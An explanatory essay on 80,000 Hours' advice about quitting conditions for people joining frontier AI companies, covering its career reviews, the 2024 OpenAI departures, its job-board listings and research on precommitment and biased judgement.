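# 80,000 Hours' advice on setting quitting conditions before joining a frontier AI company

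## What does 80,000 Hours say about leaving a frontier AI company?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good. Its name refers to the length of a typical working life, 40 years at 2,000 hours a year. Cofounder Benjamin Todd said in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the organisation grew out of a 2010 talk at Oxford. Its staff write career reviews, which assess individual career paths and who should consider them. They also run a podcast of long interviews, a free advice service and a public job board of selected vacancies. In *80 000 hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus* (2025), the organisation announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go safely. Its *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* collects advice for people who want to do this.

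Much of the work on making AI safe happens at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. 80,000 Hours thinks these companies could also build a system that causes a catastrophe, and that most jobs at them bring that system closer. Its career review, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), gives the recommendation "it's complicated". Such a job may be the best career option for some readers, but some of these jobs may be extremely harmful. 80,000 Hours has therefore always given advice on leaving alongside its advice on joining.

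### Readiness, reassessment and quitting conditions

People can prepare for leaving in several ways that are easy to confuse. Readiness to quit means having the savings, outside contacts and frame of mind to resign if that comes to seem right. A reassessment point is an event or date, named in advance, at which an employee will reconsider whether to stay, with no commitment to leave. A quitting condition is an event or state of affairs, also named in advance, that the employee has already decided to leave over if it occurs.

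Suppose a security engineer joins an AI company to protect its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. If she has saved a year's living costs, she is ready to quit. If she has told a friend that she will reconsider her job if the company moves her to other work, she has a reassessment point. If she has told the friend that she will resign in that case, she has a quitting condition. With a quitting condition, she makes most of the judgement now and later only has to recognise that the event has happened, while with readiness alone she still has the whole judgement to make.

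### The career review in 2023 and 2024

The first version of the review dates from June 2023, when 80,000 Hours still wrote of "leading AI labs". Its list of ways to limit the downsides of such a job ended with "Be ready to switch". 80,000 Hours advised readers to avoid any financial or psychological situation that would make it really hard to move to work more exclusively focused on doing good. It also advised them to ask themselves constantly whether they could make that move, and whether their decisions would make it harder.

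80,000 Hours also listed people who should probably not work at an AI lab. They included people who cannot follow tight security practices and people who are not financially or psychologically prepared to leave if leaving starts to seem right. The list also included people who are more sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure, because they are more likely to end up doing things they would not currently endorse. 80,000 Hours recommended having enough savings to live for at least 6 to 12 months without a salary, but this was its advice for any career path. It did not work out a figure specific to giving up an AI company's pay.

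80,000 Hours mentioned resignation once more, in a passage on employees as the "conscience" of an organisation. It wrote that someone who sees something really harmful occurring can consider internal complaints, whistleblowing or even resigning. This is a loose quitting condition, because the employee decides on the spot what counts as really harmful, and resigning is only one of the responses to consider. *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, a later version on 80,000 Hours' own site, replaces "lab" with "company" in most places and gives the same advice on switching and savings.

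In May 2024 the organisation decided to rewrite the review because events of the past year, including the departures of safety staff from OpenAI, had made it more concerned about these companies. Koehler (2024) presented the new text on its behalf at the end of August in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* "Be ready to switch" had become "Be ready to quit", and most of the paragraph beneath was kept, with an added request that readers keep both financial resources and intellectual influences outside the company. In the summary, where it had asked readers in 2023 to take real care in working out whether a role was harmful, the organisation now also asked them to be willing to leave in practice if they came to think it was.

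Koehler's advice about outside influences was that employees should keep friends elsewhere and avoid a position where everyone they talk to has an income that depends on the company's success. The 2023 version had already suggested spending time with the wider AI safety community. The revision made close contact with other people focused on catastrophic risk its top piece of advice, on the grounds that they can help an employee stay, leave or change the work, whichever is right.

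The revision is also franker about money. Koehler wrote that pay is often so high that some people find it hard to decide to leave, and that pay packages often reward staying, at least for the first few years. Some employees then stay longer than they think they should, hence the term "golden handcuffs". Governments and independent evaluators may also worry about hiring a former employee who still holds a stake in the company. The revised advice on savings is more insistent, but it no longer includes the figure of 6 to 12 months or any other figure.

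The description of who should apply changed in a similar way. The 2023 version warned some people off, while in 2024 Koehler described who would fit better, including people "less sensitive than average" to incentives and social pressure. Someone of average sensitivity wasn't covered by the warning but doesn't meet the newer description. However, meeting that description is a point in an applicant's favour rather than a requirement, whereas the 2023 warning gave people a reason to stay out.

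The 2024 text's advice on role changes is the closest it comes to naming a quitting condition in advance. It says employees should notice and act if their job changes so that it no longer has the effect they wanted, or if someone steers them towards a role that seems harmful. 80,000 Hours had heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for different ones. The advice stops short of a quitting condition because Koehler asked only for action, which could mean talking to a manager. She also warned elsewhere that complaints and resignations will often make no difference or could backfire.

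Neither version tells readers to write down the circumstances in which they would resign. Both advise them to have the means and willingness to leave and to keep questioning themselves, but rely on employees to recognise when to go. Someone could follow either version fully, with ample savings and sceptical friends, and still not have decided what would make her leave. The review now on 80,000 Hours' site gives August 2024 as the date of its last substantial update. It has had small edits since, for instance on OpenAI's 2025 legal struggle over control by its nonprofit, but its advice on quitting matches Koehler's word for word.

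80,000 Hours has since addressed people already inside the companies, in a 2026 page called *What should you do next?* It tells them that they have rare expertise and influence, which may disappear soon, and offers them individual advice. Its examples include employees who pressed OpenAI from within over the company's political activities, and two people who left: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The organisation presents both staying to press for change and leaving as good uses of leverage, and gives no rule for choosing between them.

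### Todd's suggestion in 2026

Todd went further than the review in a 26 May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast independent of 80,000 Hours. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked him how people can tell whether they would stay true to their values inside a frontier AI company when doing so required a real sacrifice. According to the machine-generated transcript, Todd first said that applicants should think of the company as a political actor with many incentives, and should look at whether it had made the hard decision in particular cases and kept its commitments.

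He added that assessing yourself is harder because of bias. He suggested "just one small technique", cultivating close friends who are willing to challenge you, and potentially making written commitments to them such as "if this type of thing happens, I will do this". He said that standards slide gradually and that it helps to have some precommitment (a decision made now to guide your later self) and a line at which to reassess.

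Todd's answer contains two different devices, a promise to a friend and a line at which to reassess. The promise is a quitting condition only if the person promises to resign, and Todd's wording would equally cover a promise to complain or to ask for a transfer. The line only commits an employee to reconsider, so they could reach it, think hard, and stay. Todd did not choose between the two or give an example of an event worth writing down. He also did not rely much on either. He went straight on to say that people grow more similar to their colleagues, and advised listeners to be sceptical of their ability to resist this and to pick the right culture in the first place.

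Earlier in the conversation, he had been blunter about joining. He said it is very convenient to conclude that the most impactful job is at a famous, fast-growing company with high pay, so people who reach that conclusion should question their motives and have a concrete strategy. He thought most people cannot keep working at a company whose mission they reject, and tend to quit within a couple of years.

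Todd has some authority on this subject. He ran 80,000 Hours for its first ten years, and Koehler thanked him for feedback on the 2024 career review. The interview came out on the day his rewritten book was released in the US. 80,000 Hours (2026) describes the book as a framework for career decisions in uncertain times, and Todd told the organisation that it distils 15 years of thinking. But he suggested setting quitting conditions in advance while speaking in an interview, and the career review only advises being ready to leave.

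Two guests on the organisation's podcast have given related advice about joining these companies. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, said that people who care about safety can do much better with a plan than by simply going to work at a frontier company. Asked about the less safety-minded companies, he said that he finds it somewhat hard to hold views very different from those of the people around him, and that anyone who finds it as hard as he does, or harder, probably should not work there. This is close to the 2023 warning about social pressure, except that Nanda includes himself among the people he is warning.

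Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, told Wiblin, the podcast's host, that the company was managing to compete at the frontier while caring most about safety, but that this might not last. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and said he was not a neutral party. He also cofounded 80,000 Hours' largest funder. His caveat is still useful, because anyone who joins for the reason he gave could write down beforehand what would show that the company was no longer doing both.

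### What to ask before joining

A person's reasons for taking a job can suggest conditions for keeping it. Nick Joseph, who manages the team at Anthropic that trains its new models, described how to test those reasons in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Wiblin had raised the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's objection that people worried about AI risk should not take capabilities roles, the jobs whose main effect is to make models more powerful. Joseph partly agreed. He was sceptical of taking such a job to build skills for later, because he thought the field was growing so fast that the best time to have an impact was now. He was less convinced that the work does harm on balance, but wanted applicants to think through what their contribution would lead to.

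Joseph advised applicants to ask people at the company how its work on capabilities leads to a better outcome, and to judge whether the answer is persuasive. They should then ask its safety team, and safety researchers elsewhere, whether they think joining is good. The company's track record and governance help show whether it will carry out the plan it describes, and Joseph suggested that applicants ask themselves whether they are confident that this is what will happen over the next five years. After deciding, he said, people should keep re-evaluating and seeking other opinions.

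The answers are largely predictions, so an applicant could note at the outset what would show them to be wrong. Joseph did not suggest this. He said he should frequently ask whether his own job was the highest-impact work open to him, and reassess. The career review recommends the same open-ended habit.

Some of the evidence that reassured Joseph is weaker than he thought. Before Anthropic launched its Opus model, his team lacked the capacity for a critical research project, so Ethan Perez, one of the company's safety leads, worked on it for two weeks with most of his own team. Joseph concluded that the safety staff also thought it critical for Anthropic to stay at the frontier. They may well have thought so, but Koehler warned applicants that companies end up with staff who believe in their decisions. Researchers outside the company are therefore a better check on that view.

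Joseph and Koehler also differ over what to do about harmful work. If Joseph thought Anthropic was doing something bad for the world, he would write up his case and send it to the person responsible. He said opting out would accomplish little because someone else would do the work. Koehler considered the same argument as a reason for taking a harmful job and found it weak. A job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful, and common-sense morality weighs strongly against doing harmful work even if someone else would do it otherwise. Joseph's view favours an employee promising a friend to object, while Koehler's gives more support to promising to leave.

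### Who said what, and how firmly

| Who | When | What they advise | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, career review | June 2023 | Readiness: be able to switch jobs, with 6 to 12 months of savings | Written advice; people who could not leave should probably not join |
| Koehler, for 80,000 Hours | August 2024, still in place | Readiness: be able and willing to quit, with money and influences outside the company | Written advice; contact with risk-focused people comes first |
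| Joseph, to 80,000 Hours | 2024 | Questions before joining, then re-evaluation with no fixed date or event | One Anthropic manager's suggestions |
| Todd, on The Cognitive Revolution | May 2026 | Written commitments to friends, and a line at which to reassess | A spoken suggestion, offered as one small technique |

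## How did the 2024 departures from OpenAI change the advice and the job board?

Until 2024, someone could find a job at OpenAI through the 80,000 Hours job board without reading the site's cautious career review. The board listed vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic under the line "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career", with a button that linked to the company's own advertisement.

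### Complaints before the departures

In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen, who helps run a training programme for AI safety researchers, emailed 80,000 Hours about these listings. Some were for roles with no obvious link to safety, such as IT support engineer at OpenAI and technical product manager at Anthropic. Ellen guessed that at least half of the board's audience knew little about the companies' records, and asked for a warning in the job descriptions. 80,000 Hours took down one listing, for a software engineer, and otherwise referred him to its articles.

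Ellen made the complaint public in February 2024. Benjamin Hilton, who had written the 2023 career review, replied that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, even in non-safety roles, and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs. Ellen answered that the review left readers to work out whether a job was harmful, while the job board sent them to apply before they had done so. He liked the review's section on limiting the downsides, which included the advice to be ready to switch jobs, and suggested linking to it just above the button, where people about to apply would see it. In a later comment on Raemon's *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024), Ellen said staff had not responded to his further points.

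### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and had publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing power. In spring 2024 several senior members of the team resigned, citing a lack of support. 80,000 Hours wrote that the team had reportedly not received the promised computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Raemon pointed out that the promise covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had at the time, which was probably a small share of what it would have in later years. Raemon also thought the company had not come close to keeping the promise.

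The way OpenAI treated people who left became a second scandal. Until May 2024, it used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that spring, although he expected to lose his shares. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry.

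These agreements undermined 80,000 Hours' existing advice to have enough money to leave, because an employee who counted vested shares as savings was relying on money that OpenAI might try to withhold. An earlier group of safety staff had left in 2021 to found Anthropic, and Raemon guessed that most of the earlier leavers had signed such agreements. If so, applicants could infer little about the company from their silence.

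### The case for removing OpenAI from the board

On 3 July 2024, Raymond Arnold, who posts online as Raemon, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum for delisting OpenAI from the job board. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and 80,000 Hours is one of its best-known organisations. Arnold gave four main reasons: the broken promise on computing power, the exit agreements, former board member Helen Toner's account of chief executive Sam Altman misleading the board, and former employees' warnings that the company was not on track to handle very powerful AI safely.

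He objected to sending people to OpenAI through a job board, which gives them little context, but he did not think that everyone should refuse to work there. He thought that doing useful safety work at OpenAI would take someone with an explicit plan for dealing with its culture and the ability to keep their own judgement under pressure. He estimated that roughly the top half a percent of people in effective altruism would qualify, and thought that they would have good contacts at OpenAI and would not need the board. He did not object to 80,000 Hours publishing its career review, though he disagreed with it and thought it was out of date.

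One commenter objected that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better for safety-conscious people to have them. Raemon agreed that this made the effect of any one hire close to zero. He still expected slight harm on average, because OpenAI was good at hiring competent people and moving them into capabilities work. This prediction is hard to check from outside, though it fits what 80,000 Hours had heard about applicants being steered.

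### The job board's defence

Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, replied within hours and agreed that OpenAI had been significantly manipulative. Barnes had also lost confidence that the company would prioritise work on existential safety. Since the previous month's news stories, the board had listed only information security and direct safety jobs at OpenAI. It had previously also listed jobs less directly related to safety.

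Barnes nonetheless wanted to keep the remaining listings, because the board recommends roles and does not endorse organisations. According to its FAQ, the board aimed to show people jobs where they could work on important problems or build career capital (skills and connections for later work). Some of those jobs were at organisations whose mission Barnes disagreed with.

The argument is strongest for information security. Even a reckless company wants to stop competitors from stealing its models, and preventing theft also makes the world safer, so the employee and the company share a goal. Raemon weakly disagreed but didn't press the point. The argument is weaker for safety research, because a company can benefit from appearing to do it even if the work doesn't reduce risk.

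Raemon asked how Barnes would recognise a job that OpenAI called "alignment" but that mainly improved its products. He put a 60% chance on one research job then on the board being mostly capabilities work. Barnes replied that 80,000 Hours already left some supposed safety jobs at OpenAI off the board, and judged the rest largely by the company's descriptions of each team. OpenAI described the team Raemon had asked about as working to keep AI systems under human direction as they become too capable for people to supervise. Barnes did not expect such descriptions to be outright lies.

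Raemon thought this put too much trust in a company that had just broken a written promise of computing power to a safety team. He had also cited OpenAI's decision to allow military uses of its models, but struck this out after another commenter, Habryka, argued that OpenAI had never promised otherwise. The promise on computing power was the better example because it concerned the resources safety staff would have, which an applicant needs to know about.

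When asked what would change the decision, Barnes named two events that would count against listing a team's jobs: the team publishing no relevant safety research within about a year, or OpenAI rewriting the team's goal to put less emphasis on safety. Anyone joining one of those teams could adopt the same events as points at which to reassess their own decision. But these events would miss some failures, because a team could keep its stated goal and go on publishing even if the company withheld the computing power it needed, as the superalignment team complained OpenAI had done.

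### Do readers take a listing as an endorsement?

Several people in Raemon's thread thought that readers would miss Barnes's distinction between roles and organisations. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that 80,000 Hours is known for helping people do good and does endorse many of the organisations it lists, so readers will assume that it endorses the others too. He proposed splitting the job board into one section for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and another for any job that might be impactful. He also said he would reconsider if a survey found that fewer than 10% of visitors saw a listing as a partial endorsement. Nobody in the discussion had such a survey, so both sides were guessing how readers interpreted the listings.

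A commenter named Rebecca argued that, whatever readers assume, 80,000 Hours has to believe a newcomer could do a job well before recommending it, and that this depends on how the organisation is run. A safety researcher who is denied computing power may neither reduce risk nor learn much. On this view, 80,000 Hours cannot set aside its doubts about OpenAI when it recommends a research job there, although it might do so for a security job.

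Another commenter, Elizabeth, asked who would benefit from the listings. Because OpenAI was the most publicised AI company in the world, she thought anyone who learned of its safety jobs only through the board was unlikely to be good at them. She acknowledged an exception for security jobs, since a good security engineer might never have considered OpenAI. Jeff Kaufman, who had defended listing impactful jobs at bad employers, conceded that he was not convinced the OpenAI safety listings would improve anyone's plans. He also saw little harm in them if readers paid attention to disclaimers.

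### How the warning changed

80,000 Hours kept the listings and rewrote the accompanying text. Barnes admitted that the existing disclaimer was a stopgap written as the news was breaking, and replaced it two days after Raemon's post. 80,000 Hours revised the text again in August.

| When | What 80,000 Hours wrote about OpenAI on the board |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | An AI research and deployment company, with roles in alignment and safety |
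| Early July 2024 | A "leading" company that is in the news over its safety work; the career review covers "considerations" about working there |
| 5 July 2024 | 80,000 Hours recommends specific positions and does not necessarily recommend others |
| 8 August 2024 | A "frontier" company where 80,000 Hours "posts" specific opportunities; the review covers "concerns about doing harm"; there are also concerns about HR practices |
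| March 2026 | 80,000 Hours has concerns about the company's safety record and recommends almost none of its roles |

The August text is close to a draft that Raemon offered in the thread, and it uses his word "frontier", which he thought conferred less status than "leading". It omits his sentence telling applicants to judge for themselves whether a role did more good than harm. He called the new text an improvement. It is unclear how many applicants noticed the warnings, as one reader looked for the disclaimer in late July and could not find it.

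The note on HR practices linked to a news article about contract clauses that discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Neel Nanda suggested a different article, on OpenAI's threats to take back shares it had already paid out, because that was what he would warn a friend about before they joined. The threat to shares was the more useful warning for someone planning how they might leave.

### What else changed in the career review

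The revised review, published the same month, changed the advice on leaving and set out 80,000 Hours' concerns about OpenAI by name. It described how the board had dismissed Altman in autumn 2023 for alleged dishonesty and he had returned after employees threatened to leave. During the dispute, Altman had seemed willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit mission would no longer bind them. 80,000 Hours wrote that these events raised doubts about whether OpenAI's leadership or structure would reliably put safety first. It also thought the superalignment resignations suggested that OpenAI was investing less in safety than its public statements had implied.

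80,000 Hours also revised the list of drawbacks at the top, adding that financial and social incentives might make it harder to think objectively about risks. In the July thread, Peter Barnett had complained that the old list played down the danger of helping to build harmful AI. The new version moved that danger from second to first on the list.

80,000 Hours also gave less weight to changing a company from within. It wrote that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason for taking a job, though it could be a bonus for someone with another way of having an impact. The superalignment resignations support this change, since even senior staff to whom OpenAI had made a public promise did not get what they said they needed. The advice also gives an employee something clearer to watch for, because she can tell when she is no longer able to do a particular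 piece of research more easily than when to give up on improving the culture, where she could always hope to succeed next year.

The revised review is closer to Raemon than to Barnes on how to judge a company. 80,000 Hours told readers to look for costly evidence of a company's plans, such as large expenditures and corporate deals, rather than rely only on its statements or its staff. It also referred them to AI Lab Watch, which scores the companies' safety practices and at the time ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second.

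80,000 Hours' verdict remained "it's complicated", and it still thought that some roles at these companies were among the most impactful jobs anywhere. It kept the principle behind Barnes's defence, that a person in a well-chosen role can reduce risk even if the company as a whole is increasing it. It also kept the argument about career capital, but dropped the 2023 remark that the top labs have excellent reputations.

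### The listings since 2024

In a later forum discussion, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller complained that the job board listed dozens of jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including some in capabilities development and lobbying. Barnes replied that the board's policy was not to post capabilities roles at frontier companies, and asked which listings Miller meant. Miller did not name any, and argued instead that safety research at these companies is pointless because nobody has shown that superintelligent AI can be controlled. His claim about capabilities listings is therefore less well supported than the 2023 claim by Ellen, who named specific jobs.

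The policy clearly breaks with Hilton's position of February 2024, when the main reason for listing non-safety roles was their value. It is also stricter than the career review, in which 80,000 Hours advises against such roles unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leadership and structures.

Barnes also said in the same discussion that 80,000 Hours would not post a job it thought harmful in the hope that its readers would do less damage than someone else, because that was too morally fraught to propose to a stranger. It might post a job in which the average recruit would do harm but a better-informed reader would do good, though Barnes could not think of an example.

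By March 2026, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* listing page showed 30 open roles, all in safety, policy or security. 80,000 Hours included the policy roles although it wrote on the page that it was only confident in recommending safety and security work. It also wrote that it recommends almost no roles at OpenAI, which is consistent with the listings because 30 jobs are a small fraction of the company's vacancies. 80,000 Hours said it kept them because OpenAI may build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, within the next decade, and safety and security work there could then be extremely important. It invited anyone with an offer from OpenAI to get in touch for advice.

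The warning on 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic* page, also from 2026, is harsher in some respects, though it covers frontier companies in general. 80,000 Hours wrote that these companies are rushing towards AI that can improve itself, and called this "gambling with our future". It advised readers to take a safety role only if they had a confident case for its impact compared with their other options, and had run that case by other people. The page listed 38 roles, again limited to safety, policy and security.

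This is much closer to what Ellen and Raemon wanted applicants to see. It sets a test for accepting a job, whereas the 2024 disclaimers mostly explained what a listing did not mean. However, neither page mentions leaving, so an applicant still has to open the career review to find the advice on being ready to quit.

### 80,000 Hours' ties to AI companies

80,000 Hours also has a financial connection to the companies it assesses, through Karnofsky and the funder he cofounded, Coefficient Giving. It disclosed this in a footnote to the career review, adding that Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The footnote appears on a recommendation of Karnofsky's article about what AI companies can do to reduce risk. A reader could easily miss it, though it is as relevant to the review's judgements of both companies as it is to that recommendation.

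The connection is a reason to check 80,000 Hours' advice against sources without such ties, but it does not show that the funder shaped the advice. An organisation protecting Anthropic's reputation would be unlikely to publish the warning on the Anthropic page. However, 80,000 Hours still helps Anthropic and OpenAI find staff, and critics such as Miller object to that help even when it comes with a warning.

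The wider movement faces the same criticism. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and calls on humanists to lead instead. If Williams is right about the entanglement, it also complicates 80,000 Hours' main safeguard for people inside these companies, which is to stay close to others who worry about AI risk. Some of those friends may work in the industry or depend on its money, so an employee who wants an outside view would need to check where her friends' incomes come from.

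## Can conditions set in advance keep an employee's judgement independent?

Todd suggested making written commitments to friends, but he gave the idea only a couple of sentences and did not explain why it should work. The reasoning is probably that colleagues and pay shift people's standards gradually, which is hard to notice from inside, and that a judgement made before joining is less affected. If an employee has written that judgement down, she can later compare it with what she has come to think, and if a friend holds the record, she cannot quietly ignore it. On this reasoning, an employee who resigns when an event she named beforehand occurs is acting closer to her independent judgement than one who decides afresh each time.

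The argument needs every one of these steps, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

### A worked example

A hypothetical researcher joins a frontier AI company to test new models for dangerous capabilities. Her pay includes a $1.2 million grant of shares that vests evenly over 48 months, so she receives $25,000 of shares each month. If she leaves after 18 months, she keeps $450,000 and forfeits $750,000.

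This kind of grant makes it tempting to put off leaving. Waiting another three months earns her $75,000 on top of her salary, and she can repeat that calculation three months later. If the share price triples, quite possibly because the company is moving as fast as she feared, the part of the grant she would forfeit by leaving at month 18 is worth $2.25 million.

Suppose an employee told herself on joining, "I leave if the company becomes reckless." Eighteen months later, the company releases a new model without publishing the results of its dangerous-capability tests, and says they will follow. Her colleagues are confident that the model is safe, and competitors publish even less. She can reasonably decide that this is careless rather than reckless and stay, and she can decide the same about the next release.

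Suppose she instead gave a note to a friend outside the industry: "If the company releases a frontier model and has not published its dangerous-capability results 30 days later, I will hand in my notice within two weeks. You decide whether this has happened." The note specifies an observable event, a deadline, a judge and an action. On day 31 the friend can check the company's website and ring her. She can still break her promise, but she would have to do it knowingly and tell her friend.

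However, the precise condition covers much less than the vague one. The company could satisfy it by publishing two uninformative pages on day 29, or could do something far worse that the note doesn't mention.

Financial runway, the number of months she can live on her savings, makes the promise easier to keep. If she has $72,000 in cash and spends $6,000 a month, she has a year to find other work, but only six months if her spending rises to $12,000 a month. She shouldn't count her vested shares unless she can sell them, and OpenAI's old exit agreements showed that even they may not be safe.

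A year's runway lets her pay her rent after resigning, but it doesn't make up for losing the $750,000, which is more than ten times her savings. She also needs to have accepted beforehand that she may never get that money. One way is to live well below her salary and save most of the rest, so that she never depends on it. A commenter suggested this in reply to *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, a forum post in which Holly Elmore tells employees of frontier AI companies to quit.

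### Do colleagues and pay change people's standards?

Mowshowitz thinks that working at an AI company changes people's views. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a 2024 podcast interview with Wiblin, he said that people absorb a company's culture much more than they expect to, and that stock options give them an incentive to change their minds. If someone who was worried about existential risk joined an AI company and was still there three years later, he would not believe that they still held the same views.

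He was talking mainly about people who take capabilities roles hoping to gain influence or move to safety work later. He thought safety roles were reasonable at a company doing legitimate safety work. He also said people could consider a job at Anthropic if they had investigated it for themselves and were "willing to walk out the door immediately" when asked to do something that was not actually good.

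This test is harder to pass than it looks, because an applicant can only assess her willingness to quit as it is on the day she joins, and on Mowshowitz's own account the job may wear it away. After three years she may have lost it without noticing. Mowshowitz also thought that joining a company in the hope of being a good influence was probably a mistake even for a completely trustworthy person, and that people should not assume they are that trustworthy.

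80,000 Hours takes a milder view in its career review. Some of the people it consulted warned about changing your mind simply because of the people around you. Its own impression was that the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about risk, so an employee's views are unlikely to reverse completely. But a small shift would be enough to make a vague condition useless. An employee who planned to quit if the company became "reckless", for example, would only have to start taking the word to mean something slightly worse than whatever the company had just done.

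Elmore goes further than Mowshowitz and says a company influences a worried employee without the employee influencing the company at all. Someone replied that this did not match their impression of the people involved. Elmore, Mowshowitz and this commenter were all relying on impressions. Another commenter suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true of everyone. This is a good reason for an applicant to doubt her own confidence, whoever is right about how much people change.

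Wiblin explained how an employee's views could change without anyone noticing. If she holds a minority view, arguing with all her colleagues is intimidating, and she can always find a plausible reason to wait until she has more influence. She keeps delaying, and eventually she may no longer believe what she meant to say. Mowshowitz agreed that this was the default outcome. Because each delay seems sensible on its own, a fixed date is useful even if she is unsure which event to choose as a quitting condition.

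### Does an early judgement hold up?

*Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) tested whether people give more honest advice if they weigh the evidence before they learn what they stand to gain. Online participants acting as advisers recommended one of two products to a client who knew nothing about either. Product A had a 60% chance of paying the client $2. Product B's chance was either 80% or 40%, and the adviser saw one random draw from it as a clue to which chance applied. Each adviser earned a 15-cent commission for recommending one particular product, which was often the worse bet for the client.

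Some advisers learned about their commission before they saw the clue and others afterwards, but all of them knew both when they made their recommendation. Among the 213 advisers with a conflict of interest, 79% of those who learned about the commission before seeing the clue recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the clue first. The order made no significant difference when there was no conflict.

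Judging the evidence first cut self-serving advice by 17 percentage points, but most advisers still gave it. This effect did not change significantly when the researchers raised the stakes tenfold or a hundredfold, though even the hundredfold commission was only $15. The advisers also made their decisions within minutes and had no colleagues to influence them. The experiment supports the idea that an early judgement is less biased, but it cannot show how long the benefit lasts or whether it would hold for someone who stood to lose $750,000.

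An applicant would do better to write her conditions before she knows what the company will pay. Once she has an offer letter, she already knows what she stands to gain, much like the advisers who learned about their commission first.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also let advisers choose the order, in experiments with thousands of participants. When seeing the clue first cost a third of the commission, 30% chose to pay, and when seeing the commission first cost the same amount, 41% did. Advisers who wanted to see the clue first gave more self-serving advice when they were shown the commission first, so the commitment helped even people who were already inclined to behave well. But many people will pay to keep their judgement flexible, and the applicants who most need firm conditions may prefer vague ones.

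Business experiments are less encouraging about rules that people write for themselves. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, senior executives deciding whether to abandon failing new products were strongly biased towards carrying on. Committing at launch to their own decision rules did little to reduce this bias. The most effective remedies were committing to a predetermined rule or bringing in someone new to decide whether to stop or continue.

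This is a difficulty for Todd's suggestion, in which the employee writes her own promise. She might do better to adopt conditions written by safety researchers outside the company and let a friend judge whether they have been met. The friend is only a partial substitute for a new decision-maker, because only the employee can resign. She would also have to give up her job to act on her decision, unlike the executives, who could drop a product and keep theirs.

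Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, found a similar gap between plans and behaviour in financial decisions. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but they cut their gains early and chased their losses. Their 2020 draft used brokerage data (a sample of 190,000) and two experiments (a combined sample of 940).

More people also accepted a risk when Heimer and colleagues let them commit to their initial plan. If people treat jobs the same way, quitting conditions could encourage more of them to join frontier AI companies. That would be reasonable if the conditions bound them. A promise to a friend doesn't bind them, so some people might take a job they would otherwise have refused, relying on a plan they will not follow.

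### Will a changed person read the old condition honestly?

Psychologists have found that plans in the form "if this happens, I will do that" generally help people act on their goals, and help more when people are highly motivated. Someone who forgets or procrastinates still wants what she planned for. Quitting conditions are supposed to deal with a different case, in which an employee's standards have slipped and she may no longer want to carry out her plan.

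At month 18 the researcher may accept that the event in her note has occurred but deny that it matters. She could tell her friend that she wrote the note before she understood how the company tests its models, and this might be true. The note shows that her view has changed, but not whether she has learned something or merely got used to the place.

It would help if she had also written down her reasons. Suppose she had written that she would leave because outsiders could no longer check the company's safety claims. The friend could then ask whether outsiders can check them now, which is a better question than whether she still feels strongly about publication.

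But the friend may not press her. Todd said on The Cognitive Revolution that most people won't really call you out, because they want to keep the relationship friendly. Even if the friend does press her, their disappointment is a small penalty compared with $750,000.

A commenter on Elmore's post proposed that employees publicly announce "yellow lines" (reassessment points) and "red lines" (quitting conditions). Breaking a public promise is more embarrassing than breaking a private one, but publishing it also lets the company see exactly what to avoid doing on paper. The commenter acknowledged that all such measures might fail.

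The more the job changes people, the more they need a judgement from before they joined, but the less likely they are to honour it. Quitting conditions are therefore most useful to someone the job changes enough to bias a fresh decision, but not so much that she would find it easy to break a clear promise. If Elmore is right that the job corrupts everyone, the safer precaution is not to take the job.

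### Secret events, reworded policies and good arguments

An employee may never hear about the event that ought to make her leave, or nobody may have foreseen it. A researcher on one team may not see another team's test results, and if she does, she may not be allowed to tell her friend. A friend acting as an outside judge is therefore much more useful for public events, such as releases, than for hidden ones.

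A reassessment point works better for surprises because the researcher does not have to list events in advance. Every six months, she can ask whether she would take the job again knowing what she knows now. This cannot uncover anything the company has hidden from her, but she can also make loss of information a condition for leaving, for example if her team loses access to the results it needs to judge whether a model is safe.

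A company can also change a policy that a condition refers to. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) discusses AI developers' commitments to put certain protections in place if certain situations arise. By then, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced plans for something similar. Regulators could potentially enforce these commitments, but companies can also adopt them voluntarily and later rewrite them.

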